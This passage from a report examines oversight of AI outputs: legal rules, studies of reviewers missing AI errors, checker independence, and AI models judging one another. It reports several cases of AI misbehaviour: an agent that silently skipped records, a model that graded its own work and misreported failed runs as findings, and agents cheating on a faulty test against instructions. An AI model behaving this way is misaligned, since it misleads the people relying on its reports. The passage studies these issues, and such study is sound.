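The reviewers can come from government, universities, non-profit organisations or a specialist contractor, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. Scaling the review to the stakes is sensible, since a reworded email doesn't need the same record as a road closure. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, which is a weakness because its answers help determine how much review it faces. The directive also requires the completed assessments to be published, so outsiders can at least object.

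The American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It applies to *high-impact* AI, whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before deployment, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training their operators and offering affected people a way to appeal. The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who was not directly involved in developing the system, and a named person must accept the remaining risk. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices, but must explain why in writing.

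The American reviewer may therefore be a colleague of the developers, while a Canadian department can use a reviewer from outside government. US bank regulators' guidance has also long relied on independent review, and New York City requires a yearly outside audit of automated hiring tools. All these reviews examine a system rather than individual outputs, so they can't show why a benefits system wrongly refused a particular person.

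The phrase "principal basis" is also open to dispute. An agency could argue that an AI-written summary was one input among many and that officials decided for themselves. People could have said much the same about the Birmingham report.

### Does any law ask who framed the question?

Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for an association of Massachusetts police chiefs, told a police conference in October 2026 that agencies should be able to answer three questions about an AI-assisted report: who wrote it, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the agency can prove how it was created. These overlap closely with three of the four questions in a good output record. The missing one is who framed the question, and the laws mostly leave it out too:

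| Rule | Who framed the question? | By what method? | What did the system do? | Who checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some police searches | Provider's technical documentation and instructions | Automatic logs | Named for remote biometric identification; otherwise no named checker for each output |
| California Penal Code | Not required | Name of the program, and the footage | Unedited first draft | The officer who signs |
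| Canadian directive | Why the department wants to automate, once per system | Published impact assessment | Records of decisions | Reviewers of the system; at higher levels a person also makes each decision |
| US memorandum | Purpose and expected benefit, once per system | Impact assessment | General testing and monitoring | A reviewer of the system, within the agency |

The EU comes closest for a single use. When police run biometric identification on existing footage to find a particular suspect, Article 26 requires them to seek authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours. Because someone has to apply and give grounds, the application records who wanted the search and why. Police don't need authorisation for an initial identification based on objective facts linked to the offence, which would probably include the face from the shop's camera. They must still document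 every use in the police file.

Canada comes closest to requiring a record of why AI is used, though only for a system as a whole. Its questionnaire asks why the department wants to automate, with answers such as a backlog or lower costs, and whether it considered doing the work without automation. Knowing that a department wanted to clear a backlog could help a reader judge how readily it might accept a fast system with more errors. The reader wouldn't learn from the questionnaire that a manager had asked for evidence to support a decision already made.

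Legislators' focus on systems is understandable, because an inspector can check whether a log exists or a form is signed but has no simple way to check whether a question was fair. A law could still require organisations to keep the request and the prompt, which are just text, and leave others to judge them.

Unless an agency changes the default settings, officers can't use Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, for felonies or for incidents that led to an arrest. A blocked officer can go back, enter a lesser charge and try again. For each request, Axon's log records the type of incident, the charge level and whether there was an arrest, so a supervisor can see that the officer changed the description to get a draft. California's law doesn't require anyone to keep that information.

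## Do the people who check outputs catch the errors?

Most of these laws ultimately rely on people to check and accept a system's output, such as the officer who signs the report or the two people who verify a face match. In experiments, people doing such checks catch some errors and miss many others, and the share they catch varies greatly with the task.

Even fairly good reviewers miss many errors. Suppose a benefits office produces 1,000 AI-written case summaries a day, and 3% of them, or 30, contain a serious error. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they correct 18 summaries and approve the other 12, which adds up to 3,000 wrong summaries over 250 working days. The office's records would show 1,000 summaries produced and 1,000 reviewed each day whether the reviewers caught every error or none. The office needs to know its *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that its reviewers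 stop.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

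Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave the first group 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of faulty advice, because half the second group's cases had no planted error. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first group did overall, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. The trial doesn't show that the course was useless, because there was no comparison group of physicians who hadn't taken it.

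Deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself, so it helps to have experiments with natural errors too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The rest saw GPT-4's suggestion in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in:

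| What the radiologist saw | How often GPT-4's diagnosis was right | How often radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first on the list | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone, so the last column slightly overstates GPT-4's influence. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

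Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of those cases, but in the other 17, about a third, gave up the right answer they had already given.

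People also follow wrong suggestions that don't come from a chatbot. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) the clearest experimental estimate. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

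| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists that a new AI product had made them. Thirty percent is also a far higher error rate than a hospital would probably put up with. Still, even the most experienced group got fewer than half the misleading cases right.

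Other studies report much better results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. The rate is low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, and the pathologists were misled in about one in ten of those. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues inserted errors, such as omissions and confusions of left and right, into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors and other doctors found 80.0%, but they were proofreading with no other task to distract them and had good reason to expect errors.

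The benefits office's 60% is therefore a middling assumption. Depending on the work, 20% or 90% would be equally believable.

### Clinical notes

Experiments put people in artificial situations, so evidence from reviewers' ordinary work matters too. Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs.

In 200 encounters analysed in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, doctors edited facts more often than language style. Their most frequent edits concerned orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), compared with 7.2% for style. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes some doctors who edit heavily and others who use the AI scribe only for the sections they consider reliable.

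A count of edits can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed. A two-month pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* has the same limitation. Its 31 physicians rated the errors in 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, so the results leave out any errors they overlooked.

The most encouraging figure comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But these systems mostly garble words, and a reviewer can see a garbled word on the page. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

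AI scribes also make errors that look like correct parts of a note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. An initial search proposed important errors, and two AI models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the three products had written up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where the doctor could not have examined the patient. A doctor will probably catch that when signing the note straight after the call, but may miss it when signing 20 notes at the end of the day.

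Fox and colleagues counted errors in drafts rather than in signed notes. Between 28% and 97% of a sample of the notes contained an error, depending on how strict the standard of review was. Two hospitals could therefore report very different error rates for the same scribe, even if both counted honestly.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. The database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

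Most of these filings came from people representing themselves, who may not have known that a chatbot can invent a case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, and looking up a citation takes a minute or two. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

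The database certainly undercounts these cases. Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that much invented material goes unnoticed, that judges don't mention all of what they notice, and that most decisions of American state trial courts never appear where Charlotin could easily find them. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI and check properly. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

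The numbers have fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools, so the fall is weak evidence that lawyers have become better at checking. Hicks describes errors that are harder to see, such as a real case that doesn't support the point, a ruling that a higher court has since overturned, or a needless concession that hurts the client. A program can detect a case that doesn't exist, but a person has to read the real cases to check that they support the argument.

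The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a lawyer used Anthropic's Claude to write a brief. A law clerk caught fabricated quotes in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotes that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. The clerk had checked the first draft well, but nobody checked the revised one. When a system rewrites an output, someone has to check the whole new version.

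### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. In the benefits office, a reviewer reads about 32 sound summaries for every faulty one, and it's natural to read the 33rd less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this mathematically, assuming a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time everyone spends, including time spent fixing the consequences of missed errors.

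In Lijo's example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there. A caught error takes 10 minutes to fix, and a missed one takes up 600 minutes later, so catching it saves 590. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that an existing error is still hidden is e^(−*V*/5). The reviewer should continue as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute on average, which is until the chance that the output still contains a hidden error falls to 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. At that point, another minute has about a 0.17% chance of finding an error (a fifth of 0.85%), so it saves an average of 0.17% of 590 minutes, or about one minute.

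Applied to the benefits office, the model gives these results:

| True error rate | Error rate the reviewer believes | Checking time per summary | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 25 |
| 3% | 0.5% | None | 0% | 30 |
| 1% | 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 8.5 |

A reviewer who thinks the system is three times better than it is will miss three times as many errors, while looking much more efficient to anyone with a stopwatch. The last row is more surprising. If the office buys a system with a third of the errors, and the reviewers know it, the same number of wrong summaries gets through, because the reviewers sensibly spend less time on each. The office gains time but not accuracy. (Once the error rate falls below 0.85%, checking no longer pays and accuracy does improve.)

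Lijo tested the idea that reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors, but only on an AI reviewer, and people don't calculate how much to check before they read a case summary. When the AI reviewer was told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

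Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to catch. A person who doesn't know a subject often writes about it clumsily, which warns the reader, but a language model writes as smoothly when it's wrong as when it's right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Reviewers at the benefits office may also have much less time than the physicians in Pakistan, who had an average of 12 and a half minutes per case. If the office employs two reviewers who each read for seven hours a day, they have an average of 50 seconds per summary.

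Seeing the AI's answer first also changes the task. A caseworker who starts from a finished summary looks for anything wrong in it, rather than reading the file and deciding what matters. That is a poor way to find omissions, which can be the worst errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases in which general doctors had asked specialists for advice, and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the AI's potentially severe errors.

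Finally, disagreeing takes effort. Approving a summary takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the right answer and perhaps explaining the delay to a manager. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to the machine more as its output gets harder to verify. The person who saves the effort is often not the one harmed by the error. For example, if a summary leaves out a claimant's disability, the claimant loses money.

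### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. If a charity complains that a system the benefits office plans to buy gets 3% of cases wrong, the office can answer that a person will review every summary. The office then buys the system, although 12 wrong summaries a day still get through. When one of them hurts somebody, the office and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

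Green would put the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the system at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the case before the agency went ahead.

People and AI systems can make different mistakes, so together they can do better than either alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but these still scored below many AI systems working alone, largely because the physicians left out good suggestions that the AI had made. If they had used those suggestions, the combined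 plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI.

Even a 60% catch rate is an argument for oversight, because without reviewers the benefits office would send out 30 wrong summaries a day instead of 12.

But a person and an AI together seem rarely to do better than the better of the two alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but showed no clear advantage over the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). The results from Chanda and colleagues are similar. CORA was right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions for which they report its accuracy, while physicians who had seen its answers were right 82.6% of the time across all their questions. If those physicians had been reviewing CORA's answers, they would probably have made them slightly worse on average. All these trials also involve doctors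 thinking hard about a handful of cases, which is very different from approving hundreds of summaries a day.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks human review is worthless, but Green's argument depends instead on agencies adopting systems on the basis of reviews whose quality they have never measured. The records in the benefits office would let agencies do this. To answer Green, an agency would have to publish the share of errors its reviewers catch.

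### Measuring the catch rate

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some itself. In the benefits office, a small team would check 50 summaries thoroughly against the case files to make sure they were right, then put one error into each. The team would add them to the ordinary queue, note which errors the reviewers corrected, and pull back every planted summary before it could affect a claimant. The reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when.

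The errors need to resemble the ones the system really makes. The highly trained squirrels that Axon can insert into police reports would reveal only whether the officer was awake. Some of the planted errors should be deletions, in which the team removes an important fact and leaves the rest reading smoothly. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Kind of error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
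| Wrong amount or date | 25 | 22 | 88% |
| Missing fact | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| Both kinds | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The overall 60% is correct only if the system's real errors are also split evenly between the two kinds. If four in five are missing facts, the true catch rate is 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 88%, or 43%, and 17 wrong summaries get through each day instead of 12. In a similar test, reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to see how many of them AI reviewers would find. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

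Planting 50 errors gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 30, the true rate for that mix of errors could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. It's best to spread the planted errors over several weeks, because putting 50 into one day's queue would more than double the number of errors in it and might make the reviewers unusually alert.

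The team should also count how often reviewers "correct" something that was right, because a reviewer who rejected every summary would catch every error without distinguishing accurate summaries from inaccurate ones.

The alternative, rechecking a random sample of approved summaries, is a slow way to measure the reviewers, though the office should do some of it anyway to learn which errors the system really makes. If 12 in every 1,000 approved summaries are wrong, a careful recheck of 200 will find two or three on average, and about one time in eleven it will find none.

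### Remedies that researchers have tried

*Judging before seeing the output.* This ought to help, because reviewers who have committed to an answer can compare it with the machine's, but the evidence is thin. The physicians who saw CORA's answers had all written down their own first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so the loss might have been greater without this step. Everett and colleagues tried AI as both a first and a second opinion, and doctors did better either way than with conventional resources. Whatever the results of such trials, storing the reviewer's first answer lets the office see later who changed a right answer to a wrong one.

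*Checking claims against their sources.* Chanda and colleagues found that CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they didn't, so checking the sources helps a reviewer judge an answer. But when a physician had been right and CORA wrong, the physician kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. Even so, a citation that looks relevant seems quite dangerous when the answer is wrong. A reviewer should check whether the cited page supports the claim, and should also read beyond that page, as Hussain did when he found the fire service's request in the Mill Lane documents.

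*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light seems likely to have helped more, because it directs attention to particular cases, but for the same reason a wrong green light could make a reviewer less careful.

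*Limiting the workload.* None of these trials varied how many outputs a person had to review, so the case for a limit rests on calculation. The benefits office's two reviewers have a combined 840 minutes a day. In Lijo's model, they catch four or five of the 30 errors if they spread that time over all 1,000 summaries. If they read only the 200 summaries with the most at stake, they have just over four minutes for each and catch three or four of the six errors there, instead of about one. They catch fewer errors in total, but more of the ones that could cost somebody their rent. The office would also have to record the other 800 summaries as unreviewed. The model's numbers are illustrative, but the office could find its own limit by planting errors on days with different workloads and seeing at what workload the catch rate starts to fall.

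## What makes a check independent?

A checker can depend on the thing being checked in at least four ways. Suppose the benefits office's two reviewers report to the manager who bought the summary system. Moving them to another department might help them speak freely, but it would remove only one of those dependencies.

### Four kinds of independence

| Kind | What the checker has | What its absence looks like |
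|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | A boss who isn't responsible for the work | A transport analyst checks a report on a scheme that the head of transport proposed |
| Incentive | Nothing to gain from a favourable result | A consultant reviews a client's system and hopes for the next contract |
| Information | Their own access to the data and sources | A committee judges a report from the report alone |
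| Method | A way of checking whose errors don't coincide with those of the work | A colleague reruns the same program and gets the same answer |

The last kind of independence is easy to overlook. Priya Shah's agent, in the housing department, skipped twelve repairs and reported an average wait of 11 days instead of 13. Suppose the council sends an internal auditor who reports to the chief executive, gains nothing from a good result and has a separate login to the repairs database. The auditor asks the council's AI assistant to recalculate the average. The assistant writes a similar program, skips the same twelve repairs and returns 11 days. The auditor has the first three kinds of independence but lacks the last, and so confirms a wrong figure.

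A junior member of Shah's own team could have done better by drawing 20 of the 96 repairs at random, working out each wait from the job sheets, and comparing those waits with the program's results. That sample would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the skipped repairs.

Reporting lines still matter, because a junior colleague who finds an error might decide not to mention it. But a checker who is further from the work often has less information. An outsider has to be told things that someone sitting next to the analyst already knows, such as which spreadsheet is out of date. Birmingham's safety advisory group was separate from the police but wasn't equipped to challenge them.

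### Effective challenge in American banks

US bank regulators probably have the most developed account of what an independent check needs. Banks use statistical models to estimate things such as how likely a borrower is to default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on models that underestimated how badly things could go wrong at the same time, according to an opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it with small changes in 2017 as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

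Its guiding principle is *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on three things:

- **Incentives.** The validators shouldn't be responsible for developing or using the model, or have a stake in whether it passes. Banks can also tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.
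- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to criticise the model, and they need to know the business that uses it.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority to challenge developers and to take problems higher, and a boss with enough standing to see that somebody fixes them.

Influence is the requirement that organisations most easily forget. A well-qualified validator with no stake in the result achieves nothing if the lending department can ignore the report. The regulators suggested looking for a pattern of real cases in which a bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of validation. This is a good test that other organisations could use. If a hospital's reviewers have examined 40 systems in three years and their reviews have led to no changes, either the systems were already very good or the hospital is ignoring the reviewers.

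The regulators also recognized that people who use a model every day notice faults that outsiders miss, but are less likely to complain about a fault that benefits them. For example, a lending manager with a sales target will report a model for rejecting good customers long before reporting one for approving customers who are unlikely to repay.

SR 11-7 considered separate reporting lines useful for independence, but regulators wanted to judge independence "by actions and outcomes". Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work. The guidance also addressed independence of information and method. The FDIC's text calls a model's developer an important source of information, but not one that validators can treat as objective or rely on alone. A bank should also be careful not to take false comfort from a close match between its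 model and another. The same caution applies when one AI system agrees with another.

### What the regulators changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), explains that it reflects 15 years of supervision, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but is shorter and looser:

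| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who should challenge a model | People who didn't develop it, don't use it and have no stake in the result | People with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes |
| What makes validation good | How critically people review models, including the problems they find and what managers do about them | The rigour and effectiveness of the review, rather than how the bank organises its risk department |
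| How often to review a model | At least once a year | It depends on the model |
| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to error | Simple arithmetic in spreadsheets doesn't count as a model |
| Which banks | In the FDIC's version, generally those with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with more than $30 billion |

The regulators still want banks to validate models that they buy. A vendor may refuse to share its code, data or methods, but the bank should learn what it can about the model's design and development data, and keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. The bank's own staff or outsiders can do the validation.

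Two other provisions have attracted more attention. Generative AI and agents are out of scope, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical credit score, but not a language model that summarises the applicant's file for a loan officer. Banks must decide for themselves how to control the second. And a bank that doesn't follow the guidance will face no supervisory criticism for that alone. (A footnote adds that regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.)

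The case for the change is fairly strong for language models. SR 11-7 was written for models that turn inputs into numerical estimates, and tests for such models are hard to apply to a system that writes paragraphs. According to American Banker, uncertainty about how to comply was slowing careful deployment, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the room for responsible innovation. The point about structure is also sensible, because a validation department with its own offices and director can still approve everything it reviews.

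The same article objects that the regulators removed an ill-fitting framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work on one process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and it's no longer obvious who should answer for an error that passes through all of them. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they challenge their AI systems, so banks would have less guidance on answering the same questions.

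Rigour is also harder to check than structure. An examiner can find out in an afternoon whether the validators work for the developers' boss, but has to redo some of their reviews to find out whether they are rigorous. Rules about structure are crude, but a bank can't easily fake compliance. The promise of no criticism probably also weakens validators inside their own banks, because someone who wanted to block a profitable model could once add that the examiners would object.

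On balance, the new guidance seems to identify what matters better than the old guidance did, but to do less to make it happen. The gap for generative AI may be temporary. The OCC's bulletin of the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering banks' use of generative AI and agents in particular. A request for information only gathers comments, so a new standard would still be some way off even if the agencies issued the request promptly.

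British government analysts have a firmer but less detailed rule. According to the Government Analysis Function, the assurer and the analyst "shall be independent", and the AQuA Book uses "shall" for requirements that apply in all circumstances. The book covers all analysis, including analysis done with AI. But the degree of separation depends on how important, large and complex the work is, and ranges from testing led by the analysts themselves to an external audit.

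A government department could satisfy this rule by having a close colleague of the analyst do the check, much as the American federal memorandum accepts a reviewer from the same agency. When a contractor fills every role, the analyst and the assurer may both work for a firm that wants to satisfy its client. The rule guarantees that a second person checks the work, which would have been an improvement in Birmingham, but it doesn't require that person to use a different method. However, the AQuA Book's examples of assurance activities include reconciling results with independent sources, which may be the most useful of them for AI outputs.

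### Can one AI system check another?

Many organisations would like a second AI system to do the checking. A model has no line manager or bonus, so the first two kinds of independence hardly apply to it, though they still apply to a company that sells both systems. The check's value depends mostly on whether the two systems make the same mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models guessing at random would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time, but the actual average was 60%. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by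 chance. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although nobody has publicly described any connection between the two models.

A small calculation shows how much this can weaken a check. Suppose two models separately answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. A person looks into every disagreement between them.

| | Errors coincide only by chance | Errors tend to coincide |
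|---|---|---|
| Questions that both get wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Same wrong answer from both | 3 | 30 |
| First model's errors that the check exposes | 97 | 70 |

The 50 is an assumption, and the 30 is 60% of it, using Kim and colleagues' figure. The second model is equally accurate in both columns but lets through ten times as many errors in the right-hand one.

Using a checker from a different company seems to add less independence than one would hope. After allowing for differences in accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

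Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by both being right. They therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

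In the right-hand column above, the models agree on 880 questions, 850 of them correctly. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on about 813. So κ is (0.88 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. (The full measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.)

The researchers then had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the score it received, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but a weaker link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese Qwen family judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%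 of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

These studies tested older models on exam questions, which differ from office work, so their percentages are not reliable estimates for a benefits office. But both found that errors became more alike as models improved, so there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent. More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

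That benchmark also tested the popular idea of taking the majority answer from several models. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

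### Models judging their own work

A model may also favour its own writing. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI judges were biased towards their own answers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a large experiment in which models consistently preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. An employer that screens applicants with one of these models may therefore favour those who used the same model to write their résumés.

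Researchers disagree about why models prefer their own output. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) sets out several possibilities. A model's own output may sometimes be better, though the preference persists after researchers account for that. Models may favor whatever is familiar. Or a model may treat a certain style as good, and therefore both write in it and reward it. Whatever the cause, a model shouldn't make the final check on its own draft.

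It can be hard to tell whether self-preference has affected a particular result. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems and GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine, judged the 135 papers they produced. GPT-6 Astra came first. It may well have deserved first place, since it also tied for first when Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks in October. Human scientists agreed with all its verdicts on the direction of the research but with only about two-thirds of those on scientific quality, and that much disagreement could easily include a bias toward its own papers.

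A more basic weakness of self-checking is that a system may review its work with the same misunderstanding that caused the error. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their text too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If it had reviewed its report with the same understanding of the experiment, it would probably have found the conclusion well supported.

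### When agents can see each other's work

Errors can also coincide because agents copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty automatic test. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

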